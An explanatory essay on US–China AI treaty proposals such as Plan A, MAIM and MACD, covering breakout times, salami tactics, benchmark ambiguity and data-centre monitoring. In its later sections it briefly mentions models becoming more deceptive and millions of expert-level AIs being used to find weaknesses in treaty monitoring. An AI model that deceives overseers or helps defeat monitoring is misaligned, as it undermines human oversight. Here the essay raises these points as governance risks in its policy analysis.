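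When breakout times are short, even a small head start can determine who finishes first. According to Davidson, Plan A would give the United States 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, America's larger share would make its intelligence explosion about 1.5 times as fast as China's. To finish first, China would need a head start of nearly six months if America's explosion took a year, but only about seven hours if it took 14 hours.

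Governments would have to judge ambiguous warnings in that time. Suppose the monitoring system raises an alarm in 99% of years with a real dash and in 5% of years without one. If American leaders had put the chance of a Chinese dash that year at 1%, an alarm would still leave an 83% chance that China was holding, and restraint would be the better choice in the table even with no time to react. If they had put it at 10%, the same alarm would leave a 31% chance that China was holding, and a dash would be the better choice. Whether an alarm started a race could therefore depend on how much the governments already trusted each other.

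The political scientist Tristan Volpe, cited by Brewer, argues that a country very close to a bomb can easily make others believe that it might build one, but struggles to convince them that it won't. Two countries at a high AI ceiling would both have this problem, and neither could solve it just by promising restraint.

Iran and Israel didn't follow the table exactly. Iran never dashed, and Israel responded to Iran's short breakout time by bombing its nuclear programme. The United States and China could similarly threaten each other's data centres, and Plan A relies on such threats to deter a dash.

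### How much faster would it really be?

Davidson's figures depend on the estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. Nobody has observed one, so there is no direct evidence for that number. The table shows how the length of a one-year explosion changes under other assumptions.

| Effect of each tenfold increase in computing power | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
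|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times faster | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 times faster | 91 days | 23 days |
| 5 times faster, except for 5% of the work, which takes a fixed time | 32 days | 19 days |

The last row may matter most. Some research steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If such steps made up just 5% of the original year, they would take 18 days, and no amount of computing power could make the explosion shorter than that. Inspectors could do a lot more in 19 days than in 14 hours. But an AI much better than people at research might need fewer of those steps.

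Better software might not set off an explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another Forethought publication, gives about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the research. That depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality whenever total research effort doubles. If better software supplies proportionally more research effort, each doubling in quality takes less time than the one before when r is above 1. At the paper's median of 1.2, each takes about 11% less time. At 0.4, the low end of its range, each takes nearly three times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow. At 3.6, the high end, each takes about 40% less time.

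*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), gives another reason to expect slow progress, arguing that today's kind of AI thinks quickly but learns slowly. It gains deep new skills only when somebody trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Automating the researchers wouldn't help much, because most of that time is spent waiting for the chips to do the computation. AI might therefore do all of its own research for a decade or more without an intelligence explosion. The author offers this as an upper bound on how long superintelligence could take and, in the discussion below the essay, gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032.

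This is a good argument that breakout would be slow with the computing power of around 2030, but it doesn't do much to defend Plan A's later years. The essay predicts that training will become a thousand times faster once the world has a thousand times as much computing power, and that a takeoff will happen by then at the latest. Under Plan A, computing power would reach ten times that level by 2040, while both countries waited at the ceiling.

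A government would also need more than superintelligence to win a war. Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in a week but would have needed months to build the weapon. Similarly, a country that had just built superintelligence would still have the same missiles, satellites and factories as the day before, so it could act quickly only in ways that need no new hardware, such as cyberattacks. Its rival might therefore have time to respond even after losing the race, although the rival's leaders might not want to rely on that.

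### What a failed pause would cost

How much a faster explosion matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson grants that the added risk is small for anyone very pessimistic about AI. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add at most one percentage point. The added risk could be large for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects shortages of computing power to prevent an explosion. Plan A would remove those shortages, and its collapse could then cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

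Suppose a pause that holds leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 10% without a pause and 50% after a collapse, the pause reduces the overall risk only if its chance of collapsing is below 11%. If the risk is instead 50% without a pause and 90% after a collapse, that threshold rises to 53%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely Plan A is to collapse and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

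The pause would also give researchers about ten more years, and much of the extra computing power would go towards making AI safe. This work might help even if the deal broke down, because whoever built superintelligence would know more about controlling it. In the example with a 10% risk, if ten years of safety work cut the risk after a collapse from 50% to 30%, the pause would be worthwhile as long as the chance of collapse was no more than 20%. But if the explosion lasted only 14 hours, people would have little chance to apply what they had learned. They would have to build the safeguards into AI systems beforehand and trust those systems to manage the rest.

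Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall and thinks it would reduce the danger of an AI takeover, though he leans towards limiting hardware first instead of software.

### Countries that stayed at the threshold

A short breakout time doesn't always lead to a crisis. Japan has been able to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel since the 1970s. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with 8 to 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the IAEA assumes 8 kilograms is enough for a simple bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone could supply more than 1,000 bombs. Japan has never built a nuclear weapon, and no country has bombed its plants to prevent it from doing so.

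Brewer writes that many countries, like Japan, have some ability to build nuclear weapons and show no sign of planning to. He also reports that scholars disagree about whether the ability makes a country safer. One statistical study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, found that countries with this ability were less likely to become targets in military disputes.

Japan's position differs from the one the United States and China would be in at an AI ceiling. The United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so Japan has less need of its own. Inspectors have watched its plutonium for decades. A Japanese bomb wouldn't let Japan dominate its neighbours, because China, Russia and North Korea already have nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no protector, and each would fear that the other's superintelligence might be decisive.

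In that respect America and China would be more like Iran and Israel, but much harder to attack. Israel could bomb Iran because Iran had no nuclear weapons and few working air defences. An American attack on China's data centres, or a Chinese attack on America's, would risk nuclear war. That danger might make both governments more patient when they suspected a dash. It might also make a dash more tempting, since a government that thought its rival wouldn't dare to attack would have less to fear from getting caught.

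Japan also differs in how much warning it would give. By most estimates it would need between several months and a few years to build a usable weapon. In that time its neighbours could watch for tests, new facilities or the departure of inspectors, and its allies could try to dissuade it. A ceiling with a breakout time of months might allow similar patience, but if the breakout time were hours, both governments would have to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm.

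## How could a vaguely defined ceiling be crossed bit by bit?

A country could cross the ceiling slowly, in steps that are each too small to justify a crisis. Strategists call this salami tactics. A dash for superintelligence would give the other side something more definite to react to.

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in the water and argues that this doesn't count. When they allow that, he stands up, then wades about, then goes a little deeper, until they are shouting at him not to swim too far. They never get a good moment to object, because each step differs little from what they have just allowed. A government that threatens to punish any breach of a treaty has the same problem if no clear line separates minor breaches from major ones.

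Schelling thought rivals found it easier to keep limits with an obvious stopping point. Germany and the Western Allies didn't use poison gas against each other in battle during the Second World War. Everyone understands a rule of "no gas", whereas allowing some gas would have started arguments about how much, where and when.

The political scientist Dan Altman argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states look for red lines that are vague, incomplete or hard to verify, and exploit those weaknesses to make gains. In 1948, for example, the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers then flew in supplies, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counts 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state simply seized territory, and only 13 when a state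 obtained territory by publicly threatening its owner. A state that seizes something small leaves the victim to choose between accepting the loss and starting a fight to reverse it.

In later work on conquest since 1945, he found that attempts to take over whole countries have become rare, but states still try to seize small, thinly defended pieces of land. Under a ban on superintelligence, both governments might likewise avoid large violations but still commit small ones.

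A country can also cross an exact limit bit by bit. Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment by going to about 4.5% in July 2019, 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. Other governments knew about each step soon afterwards, and none went to war over the programme until June 2025.

### Thirteen slices

Suppose that responding to a breach would do a country 10 units of harm, through lost trade and the risk of escalation, and that losing the whole contest would do it 100. Its rival advances in small steps, each of which does the country 8 units of harm. Stopping any one step would hurt the country more than allowing it, so it lets each one pass. After twelve steps it has lost 96 units, and it loses the remaining 4 on the thirteenth.

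If one firm answer would end the series, a victim that looked ahead would instead answer the first slice, losing 10 rather than 100. Answering would still be worthwhile at the twelfth slice, with 12 left to save. A rival that expected such an answer would have no reason to start.

This works only if a single response stops the rival from trying again. If the rival keeps trying, and the defender loses 10 defeating each attempt, stopping all thirteen means losing 130, which is more than everything at stake.

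The victim may also not know that each demand is part of a series. In *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996), Robert Powell uses Britain in the 1930s as his example. British leaders preferred granting a limited demand to fighting a war, but if Hitler's aims were unlimited, fighting early was better because Germany was rearming. Powell's model shows why a state in this position may make a series of concessions while it learns what its rival wants.

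The slicing example can include this uncertainty. Suppose the victim sees a 5% chance that its rival wants everything and a 95% chance that its rival's aims are modest. A rival with modest aims has a 90% chance of stopping after each slice, so the chance of a second slice is 14.5%. If the victim lets the first slice go and answers any second one, its average loss is 8 + 0.145 × 10 = 9.45, slightly less than if it answers at once. After a second slice, the victim would put the chance that its rival wants everything at 34% and the chance of a further slice at 41%. Its average loss from waiting again would be at least 11, so it would answer.

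So uncertainty lets the rival take only one slice unopposed here, rather than thirteen. A patient rival would try to keep the victim from learning, by pausing between slices or giving each one an innocent explanation.

James Fearon's *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) gives a reason why even perfect foresight might not stop the tactic. It examines disputes over things, such as high ground, that make their owner stronger in the next dispute. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side can keep conceding even though it knows more demands will come, because giving up a little more is always better than fighting now. War becomes more likely when a single concession would change the odds a lot.

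AI that speeds up research belongs in this class, since each gain helps produce the next. It could also make waiting more damaging. In the table, the slices still carry a loss of 8, but the loss from responding rises by 10 with each slice as the rival gets stronger.

| Slice | Already lost | Still to lose | Cost of answering now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
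| 7 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| 10 | 72 | 28 | 100 |

From the seventh slice on, the victim is better off giving up the rest. A government that waited for proof of its rival's intentions could get it too late to act on it.

### No obvious place to stop

AI has no close equivalent of "no gas." Companies are approaching automated AI research gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand to copying short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The next stage the paper lists, without a date, is AI that builds and trains models itself.

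A treaty could limit the share of research that AI does, but equal increases in that share wouldn't speed up research equally. Suppose that a project consists of 100 equally long tasks, done one after another, and that AI finishes its tasks almost instantly. Raising AI's share from 50% to 59% takes the project from 2 to 2.4 times the speed of people working alone. Raising it from 90% to 99% takes it from 10 to 100 times that speed. Real research has other delays, such as waiting for chips to finish an experiment, so the true effect would be smaller. Still, the last few increases could speed up research far more than the earlier ones, even though they would look the same in a report to inspectors.

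Forecasters have tried to define an end point, such as the "superhuman AI researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company reaches that point roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. That is clear enough for a forecast, but an inspector would have nothing to observe, because no company has to make the choice. A company could keep its human researchers on the payroll long after they had stopped mattering.

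Superintelligence is no easier to pin down, because its definition depends on the words "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and AI is improving unevenly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models have advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A government that wanted to keep a very powerful but uneven AI could truthfully list tasks the AI did badly, and would need only a few to argue that "virtually all" didn't apply.

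### When the tests run out

Negotiators might hope to replace these words with a test score. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. This is among the most intuitive measures of its kind, and a treaty might ban models with a horizon above, say, 40 hours.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, which made it hard to place the best models on this scale. In March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra described how uncertain this left the estimate for one model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The central estimate of its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a 40-hour limit, the model's owner could cite the central estimate to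 claim compliance, while a suspicious rival could cite the upper bound from the same study to dispute it.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best public models would pass 40 hours about two months later. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The update's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". New tests for stronger models take longer to build, partly because METR needs people to do the tasks first.

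Whether an AI has crossed a limit also depends on which tasks are counted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times as long in the benchmark extrapolations as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. He takes this as evidence that superintelligence isn't imminent. A country accused of crossing a limit could also use the gap as a respectable defence, by saying that its AI did far worse in real work than on the tests.

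### One company's line

Anthropic's safety policy contains a line of this kind, and in 2026 the company had trouble deciding whether it had crossed that line. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

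METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the company's view of the risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

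METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the threshold.

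Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole company.

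The figure of two depends on choices that analysts can reasonably dispute. METR's main calculation, from an index that combines many benchmarks, gives 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The conclusion also depends on which models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be read as one sudden jump with otherwise ordinary progress, but the unreleased ones make that reading untenable.

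METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues use this to estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Under a treaty that forbade AI from doubling the pace of research, Anthropic could be at the limit if inspectors counted all the acceleration, but safely below it if they counted only AI's part.

The conditions for this assessment were unusually good. Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, had complete access to its own records and gave outsiders access. Even so, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, would have less evidence and more reason to be suspicious.

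Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the line is close. Less than three months earlier, they had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even using their most aggressive forecasting model. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on what they extrapolated. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The SALT I talks took about two and a half years. If talks on AI started now and took as long, and these forecasts were right, companies would reach the line before negotiators had agreed where it was.

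Naam's figures and the models' poor performance on tasks that need judgement are among the good reasons to doubt the forecasts. IFP also thinks full automation might do no more than maintain the current rate of progress if researchers ran short of data or if gains in mathematics and coding didn't carry over to messier work. But most of this disagreement is about future progress, and METR's estimate already puts at least one company somewhere near a line the company drew for itself.

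### A limit that loosens by itself

A limit on training compute avoids many of these arguments, because inspectors can count chips and hours. But as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models, so the limit could loosen even before a treaty began. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their draft treaty took effect, models trained at its upper limit would be more capable, "potentially much more", than models trained at that scale in 2025.

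The historical threefold gain in efficiency each year means that the compute needed for a given capability falls by nearly 9% a month. No single month's improvement would look like a breach, and in fact none would be one. To keep the permitted capability where it started, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit:

| Years after signing | Limit needed to hold capability steady (FLOP) |
|---|---|
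| 0 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After a little over four years, the limit would fall to 10^22 FLOP, below which the draft requires no report. Inspectors would then need to look for runs small enough to hide in an undeclared cluster. If the draft's restrictions on research slowed the annual gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the limit would take about eleven years to fall that far.

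Lowering the limit would also need both countries' consent. If one country was getting more out of the permitted compute than the other, it could keep its advantage by vetoing the change. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce dangerous AI, so the country asking for a lower limit couldn't prove it was necessary.

Measures closer to capability also have weaknesses. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. Companies would stay at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go on. Loss had been falling slowly and steadily, but Cotra and Denain (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the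 decline at OpenAI became about seven times faster in early 2026, rising from 0.022 a year to 0.156 on the company's scale. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points less. Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training data mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more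 reinforcement learning, which would comply with the limit but might be more dangerous.

### The quarrel over continual learning

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, relies more on judgement than on a fixed number, and it includes a dispute about this. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on continual learning, a way for AI to learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies have to publish their research, so everybody soon knows. The method would be worth a great deal of money, but it would also undermine the safety checks, which depend on studying a model before its release, and would greatly help anyone running a secret project.

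In the scenario, Chinese regulators think continual learning is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too, and leaves the details to the regulators. In general, countries ban whatever a majority considers unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power.

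The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objects that Plan A explains at length how the two countries would monitor each other's computers and how each could destroy the other's, but says almost nothing about how they would decide what to permit. Treaties normally narrow what countries can dispute. 1a3orn gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. Without something similar, 1a3orn argues, each new technique would lead to another confrontation between the leaders, like a recurring Cuban Missile Crisis.

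A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well, but would gladly adopt a better arrangement if somebody proposed one. Even if countries had to muddle through case by case without one, the co-author argued, open research combined with mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

1a3orn answered that the lack of structure could stop either country from signing. A senior official in Beijing or Washington would be giving a rival power over the national economy without knowing how the two countries would settle disagreements. Nuclear deterrence also benefits from a clear signal, since radar can detect a missile launch. For AI, the equivalent signal would be a panel of experts, who are well known for disagreeing, announcing that a country had crossed the ceiling or might have.

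The slicing example supports 1a3orn here. If the only forceful response is very destructive, the country using it might lose 60 instead of 10, and a rival could then take a slice of 50 without making a response worthwhile for that slice alone. Smaller penalties agreed in advance, such as a temporary cut in permitted compute, would make it worthwhile to respond to thin slices. However, 1a3orn doubts that the two countries could agree on such rules, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote. The World Trade Organization's record supports this doubt, since the United States blocked appointments to its appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases.

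The scenario's good outcome also depends on the technique arriving all at once, as a result that everyone recognises, but it might arrive gradually. A company could start by letting a model keep notes between tasks, then retrain a small part of the model on those notes every month, then every week, then every night. Each version would be a modest improvement on a product regulators had already approved, and it is hard to say which one should prompt the president's phone call.

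### Creep that nobody intends

Nobody in that example is trying to break a treaty. Companies improve their products because customers want better ones, and engineers give more of their work to AI because it saves them time. IFP observes that AI has taken over more research tasks from people with each recent generation of models. This can continue even if no company plans to automate its research. If a company held back, a domestic competitor would probably get ahead of it, whatever the two governments had promised each other.

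Ordinary creep makes deliberate creep much harder to recognise. Suppose the victim loses only 1 from each slice but still loses 10 by answering, and an innocent rival has an 80% chance of taking another slice simply because its companies keep competing. The victim again starts with a 5% suspicion that the rival wants everything. Each new slice raises that suspicion only slightly, since an innocent rival would probably have taken it too. The victim lets fourteen slices go by, and its suspicion passes the 50% that makes answering worthwhile only at the fifteenth. In the earlier example, where innocent rivals usually stopped after one slice, the victim became suspicious at the second.

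Better records would help a government see how far the small steps had added up. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. If a government compared these figures with those from the day the treaty began, instead of last month's, it would see the total change from fourteen small steps. The company would still have to decide whether research counts as done by AI when a person asks the question, an agent runs the experiment and the person approves the result.

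Even with good records, perhaps no one would object to gradual advances, because both countries would be making them. If American officials complained that Chinese laboratories had automated 80% of their work, Beijing could ask for the American figure. If the figures were similar, both governments might prefer to say nothing, since strict enforcement would restrict each country's own companies as much as the other's. The balance between the two countries could stay stable for years while both moved closer to an intelligence explosion.

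## Can threats to destroy each other's data centres keep both sides below the line?

A government that caught its rival crossing the line could protest, impose sanctions, start racing too or try to wreck the rival's project. Two schemes rely on the threat of wrecking projects to deter both countries from crossing. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), which is part of Plan A, would let each country destroy the other's AI data centres if the deal broke down.

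### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described MAIM in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that a superpower wouldn't stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting supremacy. It would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger its survival. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data centre.

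The paper presents MAIM as a description of the current situation, because American and Chinese AI projects are both vulnerable to sabotage. It also recommends that governments make the standoff safer by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

There is little sign so far that the threat has slowed anyone down. METR's tests show that public models have improved rapidly since the MAIM paper came out. A defender of MAIM could reply that no government has yet made a bid for dominance that would provoke sabotage. If so, the threat has not yet been tested, and two countries waiting at a high capability limit would always be close to testing it.

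*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argues that a standoff like this is stable only if each country can see the other's projects clearly and can sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. But security has to keep terrorists from stealing the models while still leaving a rival government able to sabotage them. At a ceiling as high as Plan A's, companies could put expert-level AIs to work on their security, which might stop both thieves and saboteurs. The agenda rates the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

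### Vulnerability by agreement

Under MACD, the two governments would create this vulnerability on purpose. The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own within America's reach, perhaps in Canada. The chips inside would also stop working if the rival government stopped sending them a regular coded message.

Daniel Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* why the plan includes both a kill switch and sending troops to seize a data centre. A kill switch is bloodless, but a government might worry that its rival had found a way to disable it. Seizure is crude but harder to get round. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before the troops arrived, so neither country would end up with them. He thinks a seizure is much less likely to start a world war than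 firing missiles at the data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

MACD is meant to undo the build-up during the deal. According to Forethought, each country would keep about as much computing power as it had before the deal in "cold storage", where its rival couldn't destroy it. If the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly their old levels of computing power. But they would still have the research published in the meantime, and Kokotajlo himself says that algorithms can't really be uninvented.

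The plan also needs countries willing to host a foreign power's data centres. Kokotajlo thinks several would volunteer in return for money, part ownership or being able to see what happens inside. A host country would gain real power, because it could also destroy the data centres. He considers it very plausible that arguments over who gets this power could prevent a deal.

### Would anyone see a breach in time?

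A government might try to cross the line using chips its rival didn't know about. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. New chips come from a handful of factories, and auditors could track each shipment from there. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% and used them all for a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

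The project's other figures make this plausible. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's writers puts a secret Chinese project at the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half do AI research, so the secret project would have one two-hundredth of the computing power used for research in the open. The group's rule is that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion that took a year in the open would therefore take the secret project about 40 years, though published research would shorten that.

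These numbers are uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling of secret projects a best guess and reports that team members had different intuitions about it. The writer in the discussion is very confident that by 2040, lie detectors and better verification of AI use would have ruled out any secret project. The writer is less sure about detection without these tools, but still thinks a project of this size would very probably be discovered.

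Kokotajlo adds that people who fear small secret projects should fear having no deal even more. If a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more chips, could probably do it in a few months. This is a good argument for starting a deal, but it is less reassuring once both countries have stopped at a ceiling, because the open projects would stand still while the secret one kept going. Partly for this reason, Plan A aims to finish the work on alignment within a decade or two.

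If the ceiling is high, declared data centres could be a greater danger than undeclared ones. They would hold nearly all the chips, and a government that misused them would need less than a decade. If inspectors came once a month, a country could begin a breach as soon as they left. An intelligence explosion might take about 15 days in 2033 under Plan A, so it could be over before they returned.

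Plan A would have companies publish records of their research as it happens. Kokotajlo thinks a few government auditors might miss the significance of an experiment, or let the company talk them into approving it. With public records, academics and foreign governments could check the work too, and rival companies would have a strong motive to report anything dangerous. He compares this to a court where lawyers argue for both sides.

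The necessary equipment isn't ready yet, and Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that it would take one to two years to develop. The introduction to the Kokotajlo interview puts the cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. IFP recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, and that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without a rival's cooperation.

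Davidson doubts that monitoring could be reliable enough against a government determined to defeat it, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. He suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse to help defeat the monitoring. But the people improving it would need AI's help to study the same weaknesses, so the refusals would need exceptions.

Countries relying on MAIM would have even less information about each other, because it doesn't depend on a treaty with inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges. The MAIM paper recommends transparency, among other measures, but a country that thought it was ahead might not want to provide it. Slow detection would also make cheating more attractive, as in Fudenberg and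 Koh's model.

Even if both governments could see everything, they might disagree about what they were seeing, because a training run that is about to cause an intelligence explosion may look much like one that isn't. 1a3orn contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. The United States knows that its radar would detect a missile launch, Russia knows that the United States knows, and so on, so neither can hope to launch unnoticed.

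If a country threw out the inspectors and stopped publishing its records, everybody would know at once. Kokotajlo lists a loss of transparency as one way the deal could break down and lead to the destruction of data centres. A breach that looked like ordinary research would be harder to deal with, because a government would have to act on a disputed interpretation or wait for more evidence.

Nuclear warnings need some interpretation too. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Ground radar would have shown within minutes whether he was right. In an intelligence explosion, a country might be unable to tell whether a warning was real until the other country had superintelligence.

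### Could the response come in time?

Withholding a coded message would take almost no time. But Davidson warns that a government preparing a breach might secretly disable the kill switches and have troops ready to defend its data centres. He suggests barring each country's armed forces from its own data centres and the surrounding region. China could then reach the American chips in Mongolia before American soldiers did. Even so, an invasion might take days, whereas an intelligence explosion in 2040 might take less than a day.

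Even destroying every chip could also come too late. If the country that broke the deal had already copied its improved models and methods to another site, it would begin the next race with a head start. It could also rebuild quickly if it still had its chip factories and robots. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots where the rival could destroy them too, and Davidson concludes that using MACD fully would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

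The arrangement gets more complicated when more than two countries can cause an intelligence explosion. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could no longer stop a European breach by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the chips within China's reach, and Davidson points out that China and Europe could break the deal together.

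Governments might also be slow to decide, and faster monitoring would not fix that. A reader discussing Plan A imagines an Indian company releasing a subtly better model. By the time American regulators have discussed it with India's, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. A month later, a report suggests that the models may be getting more deceptive. Another month passes before the agency asks the president to act, and he is busy with a war and an environmental conference.

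MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. If a cyberattack ruined a training run, engineers could restart from a saved copy. Repeated attacks might hold back a project that needed another year, but they would do much less against one that needed another week. Missiles could destroy the data centre within about half an hour of launch, but they would hit the territory of a nuclear power. Safer forms of sabotage, such as cyberattacks, are therefore least likely to work when both countries are just below the line.

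### Would the victim carry out the threat?

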